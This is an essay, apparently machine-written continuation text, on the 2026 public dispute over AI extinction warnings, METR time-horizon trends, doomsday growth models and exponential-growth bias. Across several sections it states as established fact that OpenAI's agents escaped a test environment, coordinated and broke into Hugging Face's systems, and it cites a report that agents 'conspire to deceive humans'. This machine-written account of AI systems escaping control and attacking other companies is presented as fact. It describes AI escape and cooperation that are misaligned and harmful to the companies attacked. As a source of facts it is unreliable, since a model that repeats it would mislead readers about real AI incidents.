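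Many of Trump's allies in the technology business already suspected that somebody had organised the alarm. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his fellow podcast hosts had suggested that the latest warnings were a "psyop" linked to the elections and to competition from open-source AI.

The dispute continued through the autumn. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, although he still opposed slowing AI down. In October, a poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) brought the story more coverage. Hinton then responded in a Guardian interview to Huang, who had said that Hinton's figures were not based on science or research. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese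 news site 凤凰网, reported Hinton's reply that he was not predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious might really happen.

In the notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna claimed that voters in November's American midterm elections had widely rejected AI boosters and new data centres. They complained that leading Democrats had responded by moving closer to the technology industry and to advocates of "AI safety", whom they called grifters. Both are committed critics, and people may vote against a local data centre because of electricity bills or water use, so such votes are weak evidence of what they think about superintelligence.

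### Four reports of Trump's reply

News outlets framed Trump's posts differently. Basu's Axios article is mostly about Trump himself and presents his attack as the latest in a long list of supposed hoaxes. Salon's *Hoax* (2026) contrasts the posts with calls for regulation from both parties. CBN, an American Christian broadcaster, uses "AI Alarmism" in its headline, while Gulf News' *I am the hoax buster* describes "growing international alarm".

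| Report | People quoted or cited | What it treats as established | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salon | Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson, heads of AI companies | Swarms of AI bots carried out massive hacking operations on their own | Regulation, after talks between politicians and the companies |
| CBN | Trump, Coxon, Amodei, a Democratic congressman, an investor | America is in a "tech war" with China | Prudence, perhaps a law requiring an off switch, but no halt |
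| Gulf News | Trump, heads of AI companies, the UN human rights chief, China's security minister, members of the public | OpenAI's models escaped and attacked Hugging Face; Trump rejects climate science | Action by governments and companies together |
| Axios | Trump, Sacks | The debate about AI's dangers is long and complex | None |

None of these stories is simply false. CBN reported that the investor Brad Gerstner saw "hyperbolic scare tactics" with a political agenda behind them, while Gulf News reported that the UN Security Council was about to meet on AI. These facts support different views of whether the alarm was reasonable. Only the Gulf News report covers much beyond the argument between technology leaders and the president, including public opposition to energy-intensive data centres.

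The reporters also described the break-ins in different ways. The Associated Press wrote that recent hacks "showed AI agents can conspire to deceive humans", a claim about intent as well as behaviour. Gulf News described only behaviour, so a reader can accept its account without deciding whether software can conspire. It reported that the models broke out, reached the internet and coordinated an attack.

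### Who counts as an expert?

Prospect's essay argues that who gets to supply the figures matters more than the figures themselves. It says reporters did "remarkably" little to question where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, because they assumed that the people making the technology must know best. According to the essay, Silicon Valley has long promoted an image of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, which makes their fears sound as authoritative as their promises. The essay quotes Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She argues that journalists treat boosters and people who warn of risks as experts, and confine everyone else to a "sceptics box".

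The coverage described earlier gives the complaint some support, since companies supplied much of the news about AI long before 2026. In the autumn's reports, criticism of the industry also came from inside it, as the best-known accusers of Anthropic and OpenAI had worked at those companies. Horgan, in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, also points to partnerships between AI companies and publishers such as the Guardian, Reuters and the Associated Press. These partnerships may create a conflict of interest, though they do not show that editors changed a story because of them.

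Coxon is well placed to report what his colleagues say in private and to judge how quickly models are improving. But neither of his jobs gave him special knowledge of how governments would respond to a dangerous system, or of whether a superintelligence would want to kill anyone. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan deserves more weight than his percentage, because he works directly on how to control such systems, while nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

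The same test applies to the critics. Bender's research on language is relevant when people take fluent text as evidence of a mind. It is less relevant to whether a swarm of agents could take over computer networks, which is a question for security specialists. Prospect's essay confuses these questions when it sets Hinton's belief that AI may be conscious against the doubts of cognitive scientists. Those scientists may well be right, but OpenAI's agents did not need to be conscious to break into Hugging Face.

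### Does fear sell AI?

A harsher accusation is that the warnings advertise the product. Bender wrote in a social media thread that they make software sound impressive, because if it could take over the world, "it must be something amazing". In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), an interview from November, she called apocalyptic warnings an economic strategy. She said that people who warn about AI and people who promote it tell the same story, that all-powerful machines are inevitable and close, which leads customers to conclude that they should buy soon. She wants the law to regulate what companies do about privacy, fraud and the environment rather than imaginary thinking machines.

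Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) describes an alarming anecdote about GPT-4 that OpenAI published in the model's system card, a document on its training and failures. OpenAI did not mention the human prompts and interventions that had helped produce the behaviour. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, and the essay suggests that companies may make a product sound frightening because this is "the best advertising money can't buy".

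Some critics suspected specific commercial motives. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. A columnist for TechCentral.ie argued that a slower pace suits established companies and their investors because it keeps challengers away. Anthropic was also in a dispute about cheaper rivals at the time. Willison notes that it did not sign an open letter defending open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, and that it called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", the practice of training a model on a competitor's outputs. Anthropic said it had never sought a ban on open-weights models.

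Trump shared the columnist's suspicion of the companies but thought Amodei's proposal would destroy his business rather than protect it. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Both views are guesses about how a slowdown would work. A light rule that only large companies could afford to follow would favour Anthropic, while a long halt to training would reduce its sales.

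The marketing theory fits the companies better than it fits some of the people issuing warnings. Coxon gave up his job, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Yudkowsky and Soares work for a non-profit institute and want development stopped, which is hard to explain as marketing. Coxon also suggested a temporary ban on improving AI and said he was optimistic about coordination, so he doesn't regard the technology as inevitable in the way Bender describes. People who issue warnings can still gain fame, book sales or influence, and a departing employee may keep shares, but these motives are different from wanting to sell a chatbot.

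Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers moderate their language in the press and express more fear in private. If confirmed, this would count against the marketing theory, because fear expressed only for show should be greater in public. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, partly supported him, writing that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. But both men rely on conversations that outsiders cannot check.

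### Interest and truth

Whether a speaker benefits from a claim affects how far listeners should rely on their word, but much of this argument treats it as if it settled whether the claim is true. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 5% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19. A disinterested expert would issue a warning in 80% of cases where the claim is true and 20% of cases where it is false. Hearing that expert's warning multiplies the odds by 80/20, or 4, to 4 to 19, which raises the reader's estimate to 4/23, about 17%. A speaker who profits from alarm might issue the warning 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true, in which case hearing it leaves the estimate at 5%.

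A speaker's motive can therefore make their testimony worthless as evidence, but it cannot make the claim less likely than it was before they spoke. Coxon's assurance that his post was "not a marketing stunt" is likewise almost worthless, because an honest critic and a clever publicist would both say it. His resignation is better evidence, because a publicist would be less likely to give up the job. Even so, it mainly shows that he is sincere, and sincere people have often been wrong about the end of the world.

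The break-ins are a different kind of evidence, because they don't depend on trusting Coxon or Hubinger. Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and METR investigated the agents' behaviour separately. Anyone who calls the whole alarm marketing has to explain why the victim of an attack would take part. The investigators documented that agents can cooperate, leave a test environment and enter other companies' systems. The attack doesn't show whether later systems will improve themselves into a superintelligence, or whether people would lose control of it.

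Those who dismiss the danger have interests too. Huang sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown, and share prices fell on the Monday after Amodei's essay. According to Basu, Trump sees the AI boom as part of his legacy. Bender has a book to sell, published in Spanish as *La estafa de la IA* ("The AI swindle"). These interests don't prove them wrong. Huang is right that nobody derived the 10% from research, and Hinton had said much the same on *Newsnight*.

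Hinton defended using a number anyway by saying that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. The comparison is persuasive because that risk is so high. Most people would accept a risk of one in ten million, so the argument depends on the figure being at least roughly right, and Hinton has said that nobody knows how to calculate it.

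## What can an exponential trend prove about the future of AI?

Nobody can calculate Hinton's 10%, but researchers can measure how fast AI improves at particular tasks, and the results often lie close to an exponential curve. Such a curve is good evidence about the years it covers. A forecaster who extends it has to assume that whatever caused the growth will continue, and the curve alone gives no reason to believe that.

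### From one hour to one month

If an exponentially growing quantity starts at *x*₀ and doubles every *d* days, its value after *t* days is

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

The best-known example in AI is METR's *time horizon*. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave AI models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4, and METR (2026) puts it at one hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

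Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours requires about 7.4 doublings (log₂ 167). How many years that takes depends on which models the forecaster uses to estimate the doubling time.

| Models in METR's trend | Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 4.0 years | Early 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 years | Autumn 2027 |
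| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.8 years | End of 2026 |

All three doubling times come from the same METR update of January 2026, yet the resulting dates differ by more than two years. The starting value matters less, because METR's uncertainty range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 32 to 106 minutes, and starting from either end moves the date by less than one doubling time.

Kwa and colleagues made a similar extrapolation themselves, predicting that "if these results generalize to real-world software tasks", AI could automate many month-long software tasks within five years. People who reproduce the chart can easily leave out that condition.

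### What the time horizon measures

METR's current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering and related technical work. The horizon measures task difficulty, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents, warns against reading it as the time an agent can work unattended. A model with a one-month horizon might spend only an afternoon on a task that takes a person a month, whether it succeeds or fails. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, found that human working time predicts fairly well how hard a task is for AI. But the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes, so an extra minute of human time does not always correspond to the same increase in difficulty.

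The horizon also depends on the success rate required. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, highlights the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. It will reach 80% only on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% on tasks of less than a minute. Under this assumption, the 80% horizon doubles as quickly as the 50% horizon but reaches a working month about 1.6 doublings later. An employer who can easily check the result might accept a 50% success rate, but one who can't will want a far higher rate and will wait longer for it.

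Even the doubling time depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and removed some flawed ones, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR considers the new set better, and it probably is, but the revision also cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, from 165 to 131 days.

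METR has few long tasks with which to test the extrapolation. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and it timed people on just five of those, using estimates for the rest. METR warns that its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and *The Customer Is the Builder* follows its rule of leaving models above that level out of the trend. In the example, the first four doublings bring the horizon to 16 hours, and the other 3.4 extend beyond what METR can yet reliably measure.

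### Why early data cannot show a ceiling

Things that grow usually meet a limit eventually. The simplest model of this is *logistic growth*, in which the growth rate is *r*(1 − *x*/*K*), where *x* is the current size, *r* is the initial rate, and *K* is the ceiling. The curve looks like a stretched letter S. Growth is 1% slower than an exponential when *x* is a hundredth of the ceiling, only 10% slower at a tenth, and 50% slower at half.

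Suppose the time horizon followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 160 hours, just short of a working month, and an initial doubling time of 131 days. By the time it reached 16 hours, the doubling time would have lengthened to about 146 days. That is within METR's uncertainty range of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023, so the slowdown would not be detectable. Someone extending the exponential from there would expect the time horizon to reach a working month in about 15 months, but it would never get there because of the ceiling.

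The measurements don't support a sceptic's claim that progress is about to stall, because they would fit a ceiling of a million hours just as well as a much lower one. Anyone who predicts a ceiling needs evidence about what would cause it, such as a shortage of training data, electricity or money.

People who expect the trend to last can reasonably reply, as Kurzweil did about computing, that when one technology levels off, another takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. The series of S-curves can then follow an exponential for much longer than any one of them could. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), another essay by Ord, gives some reason to think AI has room for more S-curves. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible program.

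An exponential trend can continue even though every method behind it stalls, but only if new methods keep arriving soon enough and bring large enough gains. If each new method improves performance tenfold and a successor takes over every two years, performance doubles about every seven months in the long run. The trend breaks if one successor takes four years to arrive or brings only a threefold gain. Past progress cannot guarantee that the next method will be invented. Much recent progress in AI, for example, came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and Ord thinks performance may level off where no such check exists. Judging whether another method will then take over requires knowledge of the research, which a longer chart cannot replace.

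### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so no date on it is special. A forecaster who gives a date for the singularity, as Kurzweil does with 2045, has to pick a level on the curve and argue that something important happens there.

A curve that reaches infinity on a definite date needs a growth rate that keeps rising. The simplest case is *hyperbolic growth*, in which

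d*x*/d*t* = *cx*²

Here the growth rate is *cx*, so it doubles whenever *x* does. The solution is *x*(*t*) = 1/(*c*(*T* − *t*)), which becomes infinite at time *T* = 1/(*cx*₀). If a quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year, it doubles in five years, again in the next two and a half, and again in the next one and a quarter. It becomes infinite at ten years. An exponential that started at the same rate would have reached about 2.7 by then.

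In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot applied this kind of growth to the human population. In *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, published in *Science*, they fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. They argued that because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger population could protect itself better and grow faster. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes their model as d*N*/d*t* = *aN*^(1+*k*), with *k* close to 1, which is almost exactly the hyperbolic equation. The population in any year was roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until doomsday.

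Some researchers called the conclusion absurd, but the curve matched world population well for decades. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), notes that in the 1970s and 1980s the curve was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts. As late as 1987, Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population began to fall behind the curve around 1993. The formula gives about 27 billion people for the start of 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion.

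The trend broke because parents chose to have fewer children as child deaths fell and as contraception and city life spread, not because of famine or lack of space. According to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), the population had grown because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies kept more children alive, while families were having no more babies than before. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). The United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

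The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, also cited by UA.News, puts the peak growth rate in the early 1960s, within a few years of the paper. The model needed the growth rate to keep rising, so its mechanism failed then, yet the total stayed on or above the curve for another thirty years. That delay is a reason for caution about relying on a trend's recent success.

The model's good fit did not settle the date of doomsday. *End of the world in 2026?*, a science blog's account of the model, lets readers adjust the curve, and a doomsday around 2100 also fits the old population estimates reasonably well. Modern reports in UA.News and Origo wrongly say the paper assumed exponential growth, which could never have produced a doomsday.

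### How strong is AI's feedback loop?

Good's intelligence explosion has the same structure as the 1960 model, with AI systems in place of people. Whether it happens depends on how much AI helps with AI research, and economists have begun to estimate this.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when AI progress would keep speeding up without more people or chips, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. Their test uses an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input. Suppose a 1% gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the amount of further improvement per year by *e*%. If *e* is below 1, the growth rate gradually falls toward zero. If *e* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *e* is above 1, the growth rate rises as the algorithms improve.

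Two effects determine *e*. Past discoveries affect how hard the next ones are. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, researchers find the easier ideas first, and this effect alone has left the elasticity well below 1. But better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which can help find still better algorithms. Progress accelerates only if this help makes up for the shortage of easy ideas.

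To estimate the help required, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year, so that a given percentage increase in effort produces about the same percentage increase in efficiency. Data on past models suggest that raising the index by one point takes an efficiency gain of about 15%. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%.

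They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point, which is a 9% gain. To reach 15% a point, the total gain would need to be more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, which would put the loop further below the threshold.

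They also think the effect has been growing, so an acceleration could still begin soon. An average over 16 points may hide a much larger effect at the end of the period. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is a good reason to doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration was already under way, but it is weak evidence that none will come.

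The effect might stop growing if AI can speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that take 50 hours of computing each, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that one to zero, training still takes 50 hours. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a real acceleration that ends when the unimproved part takes up most of the time. Experiments could be one such bottleneck, because researchers need scarce chips to test ideas, however many AI suggests. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) looked for this bottleneck in data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, but the results were inconclusive.

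Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot may do impressively well at first because it takes the low fruit, so its early results are a poor guide to how much it can pick in total. METR tried to measure how much AI agents contribute to research, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements, according to the technology news site The Decoder. METR then gave six AI models a highly optimised version of the training process and up to $10,000 each, and found that AI agents had so far made only small contributions.

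In a more dramatic result, a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) produces a singularity within six years from full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors. The two papers, both co-written by the economist Basil Halperin, are compatible because the simulation starts from fully automated research, whereas the 9% figure is for engineers who still do much of the work themselves.

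Ord doubts that growth will become infinite. In his model, this can happen only if each round of improvement takes less time than the last and the lengths shrink towards zero fast enough. If the first round takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. But designing, training and testing a new model will probably always take some minimum time. If so, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it will never become infinite. Ord does not find this reassuring, since a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of ordinary progress every year.

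### From the trend line to society

Even if the time horizon reaches a working month on one of the dates METR projected, a prediction about jobs, science or human survival would still need a measure that tracks the relevant abilities, a cause of progress that continues, and an explanation of how better scores change the world.

The measure can mislead even when every score is correct. In the same set of games, chess programs can improve in roughly a straight line on the Elo rating scale while their odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Ord also points out that METR's horizon could become infinite without an AI becoming generally intelligent. An infinite horizon would mean only that the AI never failed at the kinds of task in METR's set, whatever their length. The AI might still be unable to learn from a few examples or have an original idea, which METR does not test.

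AI has improved partly because companies keep buying more chips. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Five more years at that pace would multiply it about 380 times. Even if chips got cheaper, someone would have to supply the money, electricity and land. Human choices can change this trend too, as they did with births. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

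The link to society is the least certain part. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Narrow abilities could accelerate without broad ones, because a program can quickly check whether code runs faster but not whether a hospital is better managed. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

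Firms adopt new tools slowly, so these answers may lag well behind what AI can do. They are also a poor measure of some of the dangers, because a model that was exceptional only at software could break into computer networks, as OpenAI's agents did in July, without changing most firms' productivity.

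## How is exponential growth used against sceptics, and whose forecasts have held up?

Some people who expect AI to advance quickly say that sceptics disagree because they think in straight lines and cannot grasp exponential growth. Psychologists have good evidence that most people underestimate exponential growth, but it doesn't show that any particular sceptic has done so. Many sceptics understand exponential growth but doubt that the AI trend will continue, or that it measures what matters. Among forecasts that can now be checked, sceptics and cautious forecasters repeatedly expected AI to take longer to pass difficult tests than it did, while boosters often expected changes in work and daily life too early.

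### The argument, from Kurzweil to Shumer

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, contrasted an "intuitive linear" view of the future, which assumes that the present pace of change will continue, with a "historical exponential" view, in which the pace itself keeps rising. His example was a panel discussion at which a Nobel prizewinner said that nobody would see self-replicating nanomachines for a hundred years. Kurzweil agreed that they needed a hundred years of progress at the current rate. But the rate was doubling every decade, he said, so the wait would be only 25 years. (Doubling every decade actually gives about 30 years. To reach 25, the doubling itself has to speed up, as Kurzweil says elsewhere in the essay that it does.)

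He told the same story in an interview with the Academy of Achievement, complaining that people readily agree technology is accelerating but then ignore what follows from it. Business Insider shortened his view to the slogan that humans are linear by nature and technology is exponential.

Written out in full, the argument has five steps.

1. People imagine the future by assuming that the recent pace of change will continue.
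2. AI is improving exponentially and will go on doing so for years.
3. People who rely on intuition will therefore expect far too little from AI.
4. Sceptics expect much less from AI than the curve implies.
5. So sceptics doubt because they have failed to grasp the curve.

The first three steps are a sensible warning about intuition, as long as the trend lasts. The fifth step does not follow, because people can expect less than the curve implies for reasons other than misjudging exponential growth.

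The blogger Tim Urban brought the argument to a new audience with *The AI Revolution: The Road to Superintelligence* (2015). One of his drawings shows a stick figure on a graph of human progress, just before the line turns almost vertical. Urban thought that people underestimate the future partly because they assume progress is linear and partly because their own experience makes them stubborn about what is possible. He added that they may be judging from a slow stretch of an S-curve. This last point is more careful than Kurzweil's version, but by the same reasoning, someone judging from a fast stretch would expect too much.

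Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked on DeepMind's game-playing programs, used the argument against talk of an AI bubble in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025). The "again" refers to Covid-19. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* quotes him complaining that politicians and journalists kept treating the pandemic as "a remote possibility" long after the trend had made it obvious. He thinks people now see AI make mistakes and wrongly conclude that it will never do the work as well as a person. His evidence was METR's time horizon and GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals compare AI's work with that of human experts in 44 occupations. He also made three dated predictions, so his version is easier to check than most.

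The Covid comparison reached its largest audience in February 2026. Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, asked readers to remember February 2020 and told them they were in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger. The piece reportedly drew more than 80 million views, according to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*. Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, described leaving an AI system alone for four hours and returning to finished software. He granted that people who found ChatGPT unimpressive in 2023 had been right, but wrote that anyone still arguing that progress was hitting a wall had not used the current models, had an incentive to play them down, or was relying on experience from 2024.

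This list omits people who have used the latest models, have nothing to gain, and still disagree. Shumer's evidence is also mostly his own impression of his work, and such impressions can be badly wrong. In a 2025 experiment with 16 experienced programmers, METR found that the AI tools of the time made them 19% slower, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved since, but the experiment is still a reason to prefer measurements to testimonials.

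Several of Shumer's critics accepted that AI was advancing quickly. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing he got right*, agreed that AI can complete complex tasks at record speed, but called the essay's other conclusions irresponsible. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, liked parts of the essay but rejected the comparison with Covid. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, explained that the comparison fails because the virus was "indifferent to human institutions", whereas AI has to pass through markets, regulation, procurement and liability rules.

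### What psychologists have found

The classic experiments on the first step come from *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), by the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria. In one task, participants saw an air pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and had to predict its value five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000 if the pattern continues. In tasks of this kind, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct answer. Explaining exponential growth to them first did not help.

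*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reported that participants' answers fit a constant growth factor that was much too small, rather than a straight line. The exponent behind their answers was typically less than a fifth of the true one, which for the pollution index would mean growth of about 22% a year instead of 172%.

Researchers also studied this mistake in a real epidemic, Covid-19. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies run with American participants in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of American cases on each of five recent days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average underestimated the growth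 by 45.7%.

In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then estimated how many there would be about two weeks later. One group first estimated the number for four intermediate dates, three days apart. This step made the group's final estimates 173% higher than the control group's, and made its members more willing to support social distancing and a lockdown.

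The wording of the question also matters. Schonger and Sele's *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) asked participants how many people would have a disease after 30 days if it started with 974 cases. When told that cases grew by 26% a day, participants gave a median answer of 15,000, although the correct answer is almost a million. When told that cases doubled every three days, which is practically the same rate, they gave a median answer of 256,000. The share who made the error fell from 90% to 67%.

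Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, an earlier paper by Schonger and Sele, more than 80% of participants who answered questions of this kind expected others to guess too low, but made the same mistake themselves. Someone who lectures sceptics about exponential growth may therefore misjudge it too.

In these experiments, the growth rate is fixed in advance or the growth has already happened, whereas the AI debate is about whether growth will continue. Early in the Covid pandemic, for example, growth slowed. Cases that double every three days increase 32-fold in 15 days, but Johns Hopkins University counted about 44,000 American cases on 23 March 2020 and about 400,000 on 7 April, a ninefold increase. Limited testing distorts both figures, but lockdowns and more cautious behaviour also slowed the spread.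 Anyone who doubted the 32-fold forecast would have been right about the number, but badly wrong to conclude that there was no emergency.

Exponential growth bias can explain why a whole population is slow to react, but showing that a particular sceptic has it would require evidence of that sceptic making the mistake. A fair test would be to state a starting value and a doubling time and ask for the value at a later date. A sceptic who calculates it correctly and still rejects the forecast must have another reason, and the only way to answer that reason is to discuss it.

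### Doubts that survive the arithmetic

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), written for MIT Technology Review, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves pointed out that Kurzweil's law describes past progress and works only until it stops working. They argued that faster computers would not be enough for a singularity by 2045, because someone would also have to write software as capable as a human mind. They thought this required a scientific understanding of how the mind works, which becomes harder to gain as it advances because scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories the deeper they look into a natural system. They called this the *complexity brake*.

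Kurzweil replied a week later in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011). He argued that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen thought, because the genome that specifies it compresses to only about 50 million bytes, and perhaps half of that concerns the brain. He concluded that much of the brain must repeat the same patterns. He also denied that software lags behind hardware. On one standard planning problem, he wrote, computers had become about 43 million times faster in 15 years. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

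The genome argument is weaker than it looks, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, just as chess has a page of rules but is hard to play well. The evidence about algorithms is better, although one kind of planning problem cannot represent all software. Companies later built language models that write programs and prove theorems without first working out how the brain does it, so Allen and Greaves were wrong to treat that understanding as a precondition. Kurzweil was also wrong about the method, because he had expected to achieve such abilities largely by copying the brain's design. The economists' finding that researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first still supports a milder form of the brake.

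Some critics question Kurzweil's law itself. A LessWrong post, *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, includes the complaint that he chose technologies that fit it and left out many that don't. In drug development, for example, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research roughly halved every nine years from 1950 to 2010, an exponential decline. Kurzweil can answer that AI runs on computers, where the evidence for his law is strongest, but then the case for AI rests on the record of computing and not on a general law of technology.

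Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI's abilities may improve quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish improvements in models' abilities from *diffusion*, the much slower process by which people and organisations build products, learn to use them, and change how they work. Factories needed about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around them. AI's abilities can therefore grow rapidly while its effect on the economy stays small.

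One reply to the argument from slow diffusion is that AI spreads more easily than electric motors did, because people can use it on devices they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that trying a chatbot is very different from reorganising a hospital around one. A better reply is that an intelligence explosion would need AI to speed up AI research, which AI companies could arrange internally while most hospitals and law firms carried on as before. Slow diffusion is therefore a good objection to Shumer's warning that most office work will soon change, but a much weaker one to Good's feedback loop.

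Marcus objects that boosters ignore reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he responds to the alarm after METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. He stresses that the estimate is for a 50% success rate and covers only software tasks. He also suspects that much of the recent improvement came from tools around the model, such as programs that run and check its code. If so, the improvement does not show that larger models alone will continue the trend. People who use METR's graph as proof of rapid general progress often omit such limits, according to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum.

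The usual reply is that the 80% horizon is rising too, as Marcus himself notes, so unreliability may only delay the effects of AI. His point about tools also matters less to an employer, who cares whether the whole system does the job. But neither reply applies to work whose results are hard to check, where those tools would help least.

Marcus says that people who expect AI's exponential growth to continue commit the "trillion pound baby fallacy", the assumption that a baby who doubles in weight in four months will keep doubling until college. The comparison is persuasive because people already know how large adults get. How far AI can grow is unknown, so his argument depends more on the possible limits he lists, including shortages of energy and chips.

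### Psychoanalysing the believers

Critics also explain away their opponents' views by comparing them to religion. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and a pioneer of virtual reality, described the ideas around the singularity as a new religion of engineers in *The First Church of Robotics* (2010), and others have called AGI a cult. There are real similarities, since Kurzweil promises a transformation at a known date, with something like eternal life for those who reach it. These similarities may help explain why the story appeals to people, or why some keep believing after a failed prediction. But, like a speaker's financial interest in a claim, they cannot show that Kurzweil's prediction is false.

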